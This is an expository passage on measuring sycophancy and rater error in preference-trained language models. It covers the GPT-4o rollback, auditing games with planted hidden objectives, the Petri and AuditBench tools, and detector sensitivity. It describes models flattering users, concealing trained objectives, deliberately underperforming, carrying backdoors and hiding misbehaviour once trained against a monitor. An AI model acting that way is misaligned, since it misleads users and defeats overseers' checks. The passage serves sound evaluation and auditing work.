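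In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a total of 11,587 prompts about personal decisions and conduct. The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. This increase seems to be in percentage points, because the paper labels the models' bars in its chart with their difference from the human baseline, which was 39% for general requests for advice. That would put the models' average near 87%. In 2,000 disputes where a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

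The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. (An October 2025 preprint reported two of these, with 1,604 participants.) In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either an affirming or a critical model. Those who used the affirming model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again.

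Participants often called the affirming models "objective" or "fair", which suggests they did not notice the flattery and so could not discount it. A likely reason, according to Stanford University's account of the study (2026), is that the models rarely told users outright that they were right and instead used neutral, academic language. One reply, to someone who had pretended for two years to their girlfriend that they were unemployed, began, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire".

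In a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng (*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, 2026) accepted the causal finding but raised questions about method and interpretation. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect a different amount of agreement in each role. They had compared the models with people who had no stake in the conflict, and a second baseline from paid crowdworkers gave similar results. How a close friend's advice would compare is still unknown.

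The study shows that people prefer an affirming model at the moment they rate it. It doesn't fully establish that the raters were mistaken, which would require showing that the same people would prefer the critical model if they knew more. All the participants were in the United States, and the experiments had no neutral condition. A team that relied on any one of satisfaction, trust or return visits would still have chosen the affirming model.

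### Questions with known answers

The false approval rate is the most direct measure of rater error during a training run, and a team can compute it for any questions whose answers it knows:

1. Choose questions whose answers someone has established independently of the raters.
2. Collect answers from an earlier checkpoint and the current one, and mark them against the key.
3. Show the answers to raters without the key, under the usual conditions.
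4. Calculate the false approval rate on questions that both checkpoints got wrong, and the share of correct answers that raters accept.

Approval can rise because the policy gives more correct answers or because it has become better at convincing raters to accept wrong ones. Detecting an increase in the false approval rate from 40% to 50%, with the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before, takes about 385 wrong answers per checkpoint. The team can use the answer key to leave out many of the correct answers and save money, but it should keep enough of them that raters don't learn to reject everything.

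The dispute over QuALITY suggests also checking, before interpreting the results, that the policy, the reward model and the raters all received enough information to answer.

This test doesn't work on questions without an answer key. Cheng and colleagues point out that when someone asks whether they should apologise, it is hard to check for excessive affirmation against any external truth. A policy may also answer exam-like questions correctly and still flatter people who ask for advice. If the test answers have leaked into the training data, the policy's measured accuracy will be higher than its accuracy on new questions.

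### Planted mistakes

A team can also take correct responses, insert a mistake into each and mix the altered responses into the raters' normal work. The share of mistakes that raters catch measures their attention and skill on material like the team's own prompts. This method doesn't require the policy to make any mistakes, and it works for long reports and summaries as well as short answers.

If a team uses this catch rate to estimate how many real mistakes the raters miss, training can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the policy makes 100 mistakes in a sample both before and after training, and raters always catch 59% of planted mistakes. If they also catch 59 real mistakes before training, the team correctly estimates a total of 100. If the false approval rate then rises as it did with Wen's task-specific reward model, raters catch only 35 real mistakes. The team divides 35 by 0.59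 and concludes that mistakes fell from 100 to about 59, when the number hasn't changed.

Planted faults can also exaggerate how well automatic detectors work. The probe that failed on Wen and colleagues' RLHF-trained policy had an AUROC of 0.993 on a model with a planted backdoor that made it write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared. Replacing the probe's simple weighting with a small neural network and trying many settings did not close the gap between the two models. One possible reason is that a backdoored model has to distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, which leaves a clear trace in its activations. A model that writes a wrong program by accident may contain no sign that the program is wrong.

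Planted mistakes are therefore most useful as a minimum standard for raters. Raters who miss a wrong total in a table will probably miss subtler errors too, but those who catch it may still accept the errors that survive optimisation.

### Experts without a time limit

Where no answer key exists, a team can ask qualified people to spend as long as they need on a small sample. Suppose hurried raters prefer the new policy in 62% of 2,000 pairs. Experts then study a random 200 of those pairs and prefer the new policy in only 46%. The experts' figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it shows that the 62% was misleading, but not that the new policy is worse. The sample should be random, because experts who see only suspicious cases can't estimate how common the problem is.

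Extra time helps evaluators only if they can see the evidence. The task-specific reward model in Wen's study learned from evaluators who had no time limit, but Chandna and colleagues say those evaluators did not have all the information either. An expert could study the short installation log for a week and still not find the hidden error.

Experts can also share the raters' tastes, as Wu and Aji's experiment showed. Asking experts to verify each claim and record how they did so is likely to be more informative than asking which response they prefer. On moral and personal questions, experts may disagree because they hold different values, and giving them more time won't necessarily resolve the disagreement.

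### Assisted review

Assistance can make careful checking easier. Wen and colleagues suggest that a second model could write a critique, generate test cases, split a task into smaller parts, or argue the opposite side in a debate. For programming, a tool that proposed 30 varied tests would cover much more than the two or three simple ones that raters wrote themselves. For assistants that use tools, the most useful aid may be a complete record of what the tools returned, which would show both the failed booking and the hidden installation error.

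A team should measure whether assistance improves raters' judgement or only makes them more suspicious. Suppose raters working alone accept 80% of correct programs and 65% of wrong ones, and with a model's critique they accept 50% and 35%. The false approval rate has nearly halved, but the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs is still 15 points. The critique has made raters reject more programs of both kinds without helping them tell correct programs from wrong ones.

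Assisted review fails when the assistant makes the same mistakes as the policy, which is more likely if the two come from the same model family. It also fails when raters trust a fluent critique as readily as they trusted the fluent answer. Wen and colleagues note that most research on these methods has not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, so good results on ordinary mistakes may not carry over to them.

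### Ratings after the consequences

Some faults become obvious once people act on a response. A user who gave a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation would withdraw it after reaching the airport and finding no booking. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top score for immediate satisfaction, a 48% increase on the starting model. On one of the paper's benchmarks, empty rhetoric, misleading half-truths, vague wording and unverified claims all became more common.

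To test for this, a team can ask users to rate a response immediately and again after a few days or weeks, with a reminder of what it said. The team should do the same for an earlier checkpoint, because people often change their ratings for no clear reason, as they did in the study of personalised answers. A larger drop in ratings for the new checkpoint would suggest that its responses please people at first but serve them worse.

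Waiting for the real outcome is slow, so *RLHS* (2025) simulates it and shows it to the evaluator before asking for a rating. In three advice tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings left users better off than training on immediate feedback, while satisfaction stayed high. The method depends on an accurate simulation, and *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple one may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages.

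Real follow-up has a different weakness, which is that many people don't reply. If 300 of 1,000 users answer the second survey and 180 of them are still satisfied, the true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 18% to 88%. Outcomes also depend on luck, so they don't always reflect the quality of the advice.

Later ratings also miss consequences that the user never learns about. If a flattering response persuades someone not to apologise to a friend, they may never find out that an apology would have saved the friendship. A month later, they may be just as sure that they were right and give the response the same high rating.

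## Behavioural tests, user data and audits around a release

Before releasing a model, companies usually rely on fast signals, such as test scores, small user trials and staff impressions, rather than wait months for follow-up ratings. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, had a serious fault even though most of these signals were favourable. The case is unusually well documented.

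### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI had enough evidence to act, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

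The update combined several changes, including fresher data and adjustments to how the model used memories of earlier conversations. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

A week after the release, OpenAI published an early assessment that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published days earlier, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

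Two changes that are harmless separately can combine badly, as in this invented example. The reference model gives a candid answer half the time and a flattering one half the time, and training reaches the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$. Each change reduces the candid answer's lead in total reward by 0.6 points.

| Changes included | Candid answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
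| Neither | 1.0 | Under 0.01% |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.4 | 1.8% |
| Another change only | 0.4 | 1.8% |
| Both | −0.2 | 88% |

A team that tested each change separately would find very little flattery. It would have to measure flattery in the combined model to see the problem.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the thumbs ratings and that this reward was too easy to overoptimise. That is plausible, but OpenAI's account contains no curves of reward against quality that would confirm it. Standard RLHF uses comparisons between responses, whereas a user giving a thumbs rating judges a single response and can approve of a flattering answer without seeing a candid one.

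### Why the checks passed

OpenAI tested the combined model in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed test sets) | Generally good | They covered maths, coding, chat and personality, but none that counted towards the release tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | No failure reported | The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users |
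| A/B test | Users seemed to like the model | It counted approval and usage, which flattery can increase |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | Sycophancy was not an explicit part of their task, and the favourable numbers outweighed their doubts |

In an A/B test, a company gives the new model to a small random group of users and compares their behaviour with that of users who keep the old one. Random assignment makes this good evidence of what the new model causes users to do. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, choices between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. A policy trained partly to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, so the A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward. The fault was largely rater error, and the test relied on rater judgement again. Separating personal conversations from coding and homework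 might not have helped, since Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to rate affirming advice highly.

John Schulman, who worked on the gold-reward experiments, has suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. Lambert quotes him as calling the choice of judge important and understudied. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt. With users' consent, a team could therefore ask other people to judge a random sample of conversations from both groups in the A/B test. If users' approval rose from 78% to 84% while outside readers' approval fell from 72% to 61%, the team would have good reason to delay the release. Outside readers can be wrong too, particularly when they lack context that would make a warm reply appropriate.

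The expert testers noticed the problem but described it as a matter of tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions, and chose to release it, which it has since called the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers it the biggest mistake of the episode.

The decision looks easier in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If one update in 20 had a serious fault, and testers objected to 80% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones, only about 17% of their objections would concern a faulty update. Such an objection easily justifies a few days of targeted tests, though it doesn't prove that a model is bad.

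Such tests can be small. If the update had raised the share of sycophantic answers from 15% to 35%, about 70 prompts per version would have been enough to detect the change at the 5% significance level and 80% power used earlier. The choice of prompts would have mattered more than the number. Questions about arithmetic or history could show whether the model gave in to mistaken users, but probably not whether it encouraged someone to act on their anger. OpenAI acknowledges that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, even though many people had begun using ChatGPT for it.

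Lambert suggests the update may have been a better assistant for most purposes and may have failed mainly in personal reflection and debate. Nobody has published the data needed to settle this. If he is right, an average over all conversations would have favoured the update even with perfectly informed raters, and OpenAI would have needed a separate standard for conversations where flattery does the most harm.

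### Measuring sycophancy directly

**Paired prompts.** A team can adapt the earlier test of reward models to the policy's own answers by asking each question twice and changing only the user's stated view. If the model answers 450 of 500 questions correctly when the user gives no view, but only 380 when the user suggests a wrong answer, the suggestion has lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points.

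The model may also change its answer by chance, so the team should ask it the neutral version twice and count how often the two answers differ. Some questions should include a correct suggestion, because a model that ignores everything users say would do well on the wrong suggestions but fail to use good information.

Paired prompts can also reveal sycophancy where there is no answer key. A team can describe the same dispute between two flatmates twice, with the same facts, once from each flatmate's side. If the model tells both that they are in the right, it has favoured the user at least once, whoever was actually right. Suppose that, out of 200 disputes, the model supports both narrators in 90, opposes both in 10, and supports the same flatmate each time in the other 100. Random inconsistency would lead it to oppose both narrators about as often as it supports both, so the surplus of 80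 disputes, or 40% of the total, indicates a bias towards the narrator.

In a **pushback test**, the model answers a question and the user then disagrees without giving a reason. The main result is how often the model abandons a correct answer. Repeating the test on wrong answers shows whether the model can still correct itself. The invented figures below compare two versions of a model.

| | Old version | New version |
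|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer after pushback | 12% | 30% |
| Corrects a wrong answer after pushback | 55% | 60% |

The new version changes its answer more often in both cases, but the increase is much larger when its first answer was correct. As with the false approval rate, the comparison is fair only on questions that both versions initially answered correctly (first row) or both initially got wrong (second row).

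A single objection may also be too mild a test, because some models hold out once and give in after several turns.

**Rates in sampled traffic.** Written tests cover only the situations that their authors imagined. For a broader measure, a company can sample real conversations, have a language model mark the sycophantic responses, and track the share over time. The marking model makes mistakes, so the raw share needs a correction. If it catches a fraction $s$ of sycophantic responses and wrongly marks a fraction $f$ of the others, the estimated true rate is

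$$\hat p = \frac{\text{share marked} - f}{s - f}.$$

With $s = 0.80$ and $f = 0.05$, a marked share of 8.75% implies a true rate of 5%, and a marked share of 12.5% implies 10%. The marked share therefore rises by less than half when the true rate doubles, and detecting that rise takes roughly 1,050 conversations from each version. People have to check a sample of the marks to estimate $s$ and $f$. They should do this separately for each version, because a new model may flatter in ways that are harder to recognise.

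Traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, students ask more homework questions in term time, which could lower the overall rate of flattery. Measuring the rate within an A/B test avoids this problem because both versions receive similar conversations over the same period. It also gives the test the kind of signal that OpenAI says its A/B tests lacked in April 2025.

OpenAI reported figures of this kind for a later model, GPT-5, in its system card (August 2025), the safety document published with the release. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, relists the offline results as 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version (lower is better), so the GPT-5 scores are 64% and 72% below GPT-4o's. In early A/B tests of the main model, sycophancy fell by 69% among free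 users and 75% among paying users (also relisted in Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*). The offline test and live traffic gave similar results, which is encouraging, but OpenAI made both measurements itself.

### Release decisions since 2025

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try models early. Volunteers would broaden the feedback, but people who enjoy trying new models may not be the ones most affected by flattery.

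OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes new alignment evaluations that can block even internal use. OpenAI introduced them because the model can carry out cyberattacks and act autonomously. These evaluations show that behavioural tests can now delay a model, but they don't show that a poor sycophancy result would do so. Sycophancy is not among the seven findings that the card presents as most important.

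The card does include a test based on past use. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Replaying old tasks lets a company compare two models on the same realistic work before release. Replaying conversations that include personal advice could also test for sycophancy, but a replay can't show how users would have responded to the new model's answers.

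Other results in the card come from conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these don't represent ordinary traffic. A sycophancy rate measured on such conversations is therefore useful for comparing models but doesn't show how many users receive flattering answers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model's results on user wellbeing, policy violations and bias were broadly comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers the more recent Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, though both models more often suspected that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did.

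### Auditing for unknown faults

A sycophancy test helps only if someone suspects sycophancy. In an alignment audit, people or AI agents look for any unintended behaviour. Researchers use auditing games to test how well audits work. One group trains a fault into a model, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this objective when questioned. This deliberately reproduces the failure that concerns an RLHF team, in which a model produces what a reward model overrates instead of what the user needs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval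 for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The same teams can't repeat the game because they now know the hidden objective.

The study also introduced a way to get round the model's concealment. The model had learned in training to hide its objective when it spoke as the assistant, so an auditor can have it write the user's next message instead, which may reveal what kind of conversations it was trained on. An auditor can also drop the chat format and have the model continue a piece of plain text.

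The success of an audit can depend heavily on access to more than the chat window. When Anthropic gave the same game to AI agents, tools for reading the model's activations and searching its training data were key to their success. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed, and access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough. A developer can provide the training data and activations for an audit of its own model, but an outside auditor often has to work without them.

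### Automated auditors

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, tested three kinds of agent. One investigated the model from Marks's game and found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. It often stuck to an early idea instead of exploring others. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 75% of the time, so probably either parallel agents tend to miss the same things or the pooling step sometimes misses the right answer. Anthropic had also developed the agent on this game, so both figures may be higher than they would be for a new model.

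The second agent wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. This agent could help a team that suspects a fault but has no evaluation for it. OpenAI's release process, for example, had no evaluation for sycophancy.

The third agent held hundreds of conversations to look for anything worrying, and it found seven of the ten planted behaviours. A person then had to read many suspicious transcripts to decide which ones showed a real problem.

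Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, works in a similar way:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction that describes a situation to explore.
2. An auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools that the tested model tries to use. It can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.
3. Judge models score each transcript for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy.
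4. People read the most notable transcripts and revise the instructions.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) tested 14 models with 111 instructions. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 instructions and ran all 181 with two auditor models, which produced 362 transcripts for each tested model. Three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per model. These scores provide much less information than 1,086 independent tests would, because the judges scored the same transcripts and both auditors used the same instructions.

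Anthropic cautions that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models. If 18 of the 181 instructions gave a model a chance to flatter, and it did so half the time, its average score would be about 0.05. Adding 18 more such instructions would raise the average to about 0.09, even if the model did not change. A team can still compare two checkpoints if it uses the same instructions, auditors and judges for both.

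*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit. Petri now works with Bloom, a companion tool that examines one chosen behaviour in more depth.

Anthropic's Petri 2.0 report gives no detection rate for known faults, but Sheshadri and colleagues tested Petri's transcripts on a larger set of planted faults. They trained 56 models with 14 different behaviours, including flattery, deferring to mistaken users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained two models on examples of it and two on documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, half with a weaker method and half with a stronger one.

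An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, examined each of the 56 models 16 times. It could always chat with the model under examination, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
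| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the response, with a helper model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

These figures are generous because ten guesses were allowed. In a real audit that produced ten suspicions, someone would still have to test each one, and most would be wrong even in a successful run.

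The agent's success also varied widely between faults, which the averages don't show. With chat alone, it reliably found flattery, which shows up in ordinary responses, but it found deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs. This deference is closer to the behaviour in the April 2025 update, since the model affirms even serious errors. With Petri's summaries, the agent found the deference in 41 runs, probably because Petri's longer conversations gave the model more opportunities to give in. The summaries made the agent worse at finding other faults. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 runs to 37.

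Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the agent relied too heavily on Petri's summaries and explored less on its own. Petri's standard instructions at the time were mostly about high-stakes sabotage, so they led the agent towards ideas such as self-preservation. The result is better evidence about those instructions, and about how one small model used the summaries, than about what a skilled person could do with Petri.

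Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour made a model increasingly cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. In other runs, the agent ignored a useful tool. It never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where the tool was available but the agent had to write the prompts itself.

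Tools that read activations were less successful overall than the best prompting tools, but they helped find particular faults. One model argued against AI regulation only when users mentioned specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards features related to regulation. Two of the prompting tools did better, with 15 of 16. A team with limited time should probably begin with varied prompts and use activations to suggest further questions.

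### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers who plant faults in a model can calculate a detection rate, because they know what the auditors should find. That rate may not apply to faults that arise on their own during preference training. Results in AuditBench depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Averaged over all tools, the auditing agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models trained on examples and given the stronger training. Since the rates differed this much between two ways of planting the same behaviours, there is little reason to expect the rate for a natural fault to match either.

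Natural faults could be harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on a narrow set of examples changes a small and recognisable part of a model's activations, while a fault that develops over a whole training run may leave a more diffuse trace. A natural fault may also be a behaviour that no researcher would think to plant. Auditors of a model with a planted fault may instead report a real problem that the base model already had, but this counts as a wrong guess in the game.

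In other respects, natural faults could be easier to find than planted ones. The researchers trained their models to deny the planted behaviour, but a sycophantic model may flatter users openly. Ordinary users recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, and an auditor might have found it in an afternoon by talking to the model about personal problems. Audits may therefore be more effective against this kind of fault than tests on models trained to resist questioning suggest.

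In audits, Anthropic's conversational agent found several of the behaviours described in the system card for Claude 4, including one that Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. Nobody had planted these behaviours, so there is no complete list of them from which to calculate a detection rate.

Real incidents can reveal what earlier assessments missed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The card's summary does not attribute that behaviour to preference training.

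A company can make a more realistic test from its own past failures, because those faults arose naturally and the company already knows what they are. If it keeps a withdrawn checkpoint, such as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, it can ask auditors who don't know the model's history to examine that checkpoint alongside several sound versions. An AI auditor's training data may include accounts of a famous incident, so less publicised failures would make a fairer test.

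## What a clean result can and cannot establish

If auditors can pick a withdrawn checkpoint out of a set of sound ones, a team has some reason to trust them when they find nothing wrong with a new model. How strong that reason is depends on what the auditors could see, how often new models are faulty, and whether the team has adjusted its training to pass the same test.

### Errors that leave no trace in the comparisons

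*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of human choice identifiable if unlimited comparisons would be enough to recover a reward that leads to the same best behaviour as the person's true reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what unlimited data of several kinds would reveal about a reward. No amount of comparison data can distinguish two rewards that produce the same preferences.

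Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as the absolute level of the scores. Inconsistent raters can even reduce the ambiguity. If everyone prefers one of two responses, the data show only their order, but if 70% prefer it, the Bradley–Terry formula also gives the size of the difference between their scores.

Ambiguity causes harm when two rewards rank the responses in every collected comparison the same way but differ on responses that the policy later produces, such as the savings answer with the fabricated quotation. Comparisons that include those later responses can resolve the ambiguity.

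Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct an error that all the raters share. Skalse and colleagues assume that people choose as the learning algorithm expects, and they acknowledge that this is unlikely to hold perfectly. In the savings example, 70% of the hurried raters chose A, the wrong answer, over B. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores A higher than B by $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Two very different situations could produce that difference.

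| Share of informed people who would choose A | A's true lead over B | Raters' shared error in favour of A | A's lead in the comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 5% | −2.94 | 3.79 | 0.85 |

Suppose two situations differ in how much of the raters' judgment is true preference and how much is shared error, but the sum is the same. The raters then make the same choices with the same probabilities in both, so the reward model, its loss, its held-out accuracy and the policy trained on it are also the same. The comparisons determine only the sum of true preference and shared error, and a reward model that fits them perfectly reproduces that sum.

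Someone with a calculator can tell the two situations apart. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces ambiguity about the reward when each source distinguishes some rewards that the other does not. They also observe that most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities, so a team should choose an extra source, such as an answer key, that provides information the raters lack.

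Extending the result to questions without an answer key requires assuming that raters are equally biased on both kinds of question. Raters who overrate tables of figures may not overrate tables in travel advice by the same amount.

### Undetectable failures and unmeasured ones

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a single-author preprint, distinguishes two reasons a failure can stay silent. Blindness is structural if no calculation from the available signals could reveal the failure, and incidental if one could but nobody has set it up. A team can fix incidental blindness by adding a monitor, but needs a new kind of evidence to fix structural blindness.

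Bajaj's main example of structural blindness doesn't fit this definition. It concerns a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source training library. According to Bajaj, the library should have calculated a correction for each token, but under one setting it used an average over the whole sequence. The loss fell and the reward rose as usual, and a contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification. Bajaj concludes that no measurement during training could have caught it, but a table in the same paper lists checking the per-token values as one way to detect it. The training program already has the probabilities this check needs, so the blindness was incidental.

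The paper's formal definition of blindness requires that no additional signal could reveal the failure, which would rule out incidental blindness. Bajaj's informal version, which considers only the measurements in use, works better.

The distinction works if the team first lists the signals it counts as available. As the two situations above show, the savings failure is structural for someone who sees only the raters' choices. It is incidental for someone who also has the text of the answers, because a program could check every sum. The hidden installation error is structural for someone who has only the log, but not for someone with access to the computer. A team that calls a failure undetectable should state what it assumed an investigator could examine.

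Bajaj classifies 19 of 36 public AI incidents (53%) as silent, but this is weak evidence about how common silent failures are. Five of the 19 belong to a category that Bajaj defines as silent, and the collection can't include failures that nobody has discovered.

### How many clean results are wrong

Even a good detector misses some failures, and it misses more when there are more of them. Suppose 10 of 100 checkpoints have drifted, and a detector catches 80% of drifted checkpoints (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones.

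| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

A checkpoint's chance of having drifted falls from 10% before the test to 2.4% after a clean result (2 of 83). After an alarm it rises to 47% (8 of 17). In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds of drift after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1 - \text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{false-positive rate}} = \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx 0.025.$$

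If more aggressive training made half of the checkpoints drift, 18% of those that passed the same detector would be faulty. If only 1% drifted, about 0.2% of those that passed would be faulty.

The detector's sensitivity matters just as much, and many evaluations don't report it. *calibrating alignment evals*, a forum post, points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different at 60% sensitivity than at 99%. Suppose 97 of 100 checkpoints pass and all three alarms are correct. At 60% sensitivity, about five checkpoints have drifted and the detector has missed two of them. At 99%, it has probably missed none.

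To estimate sensitivity, a team needs checkpoints it already knows have drifted. If a detector catches 16 of 20 such checkpoints, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. In the example above, the share of passed checkpoints that had drifted could then be from about 0.7% to 5%. Even this range assumes that future failures will resemble the 20 known ones.

A second detector can help considerably if its errors are independent of the first's. If it also has the same error rates, about 73 checkpoints pass both, and only 0.5% of those have drifted, but false alarms rise from 9 to about 17. If the second detector misses the same two drifted checkpoints as the first, it gives no added protection and may add false alarms.

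### How large a change can go unnoticed

Drift comes in degrees, so a team also needs to know how large a change its test could have missed. To measure this, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, deliberately caused drift by fine-tuning two small open models on medical advice and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. One set of tests used 30 questions, each in six wordings, to check whether a model declined resources or powers that its task didn't require. When a test found no change, Kaplan calculated the range of changes that the data could not rule out.

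Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice gave the desired answer 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice, and the uncertainty range for the change is within 3 points in either direction. With reasoning off, the drop was 30 points. On new medical questions, the model gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without. In a separate experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to reduce the drop in desired answers from 21 points to 5.

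The clean result was accurate for one reasoning setting but badly misleading about another, so a team should repeat its tests with every reasoning setting that users will encounter. Because Kaplan trained these models on harmful examples, the figures don't show how much drift RLHF causes.

Kaplan argues that the language model judging the answers doesn't have to be perfect, because a constant bias cancels out when comparing its ratings of a model before and after a change. The exception is a change that falls entirely within the judge's blind spots, which matters in RLHF because the judge may share the reward model's biases.

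### When training adapts to the detector

The 2.4% figure assumes that the team hasn't used the detector to shape its training. Suppose the team adds a penalty for alarms to the reward, or keeps changing the data and settings until the alarms stop, and as a result six of the eight drifted checkpoints that the detector would have caught now drift in ways it misses. The detector's sensitivity would then fall from 80% to 20%.

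The detector now passes 89 checkpoints, 8 of which have drifted. This means 9% of passing checkpoints have drifted, hardly better than the 10% before any test. Alarms have dropped from 17 to 11, which could look like progress.

Kaplan reviews earlier research in which training against a monitor led models to hide misbehaviour instead of stopping it. However, the calculation does not require deliberate concealment. A penalty for alarms makes flagged responses less common, and the policy can avoid the penalty by giving either better responses or bad ones that the detector misses.

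*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that the outcome depends on how a team responds to an alarm. If the team discards the flagged model and makes a fresh, independent attempt, the models it keeps are a random sample of those that pass. In the example, 2.4% of the kept models would have drifted, no matter how many the team discarded.

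The post's own, less favourable example assumes that only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and that the test gives the right verdict 90% of the time for aligned and misaligned models alike. A model that passes then has a 50% chance of being aligned if the test was held back until the end, but probably only near 10% if the model was trained against the test. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the post acknowledges that the 10% is partly a guess about how training would respond.

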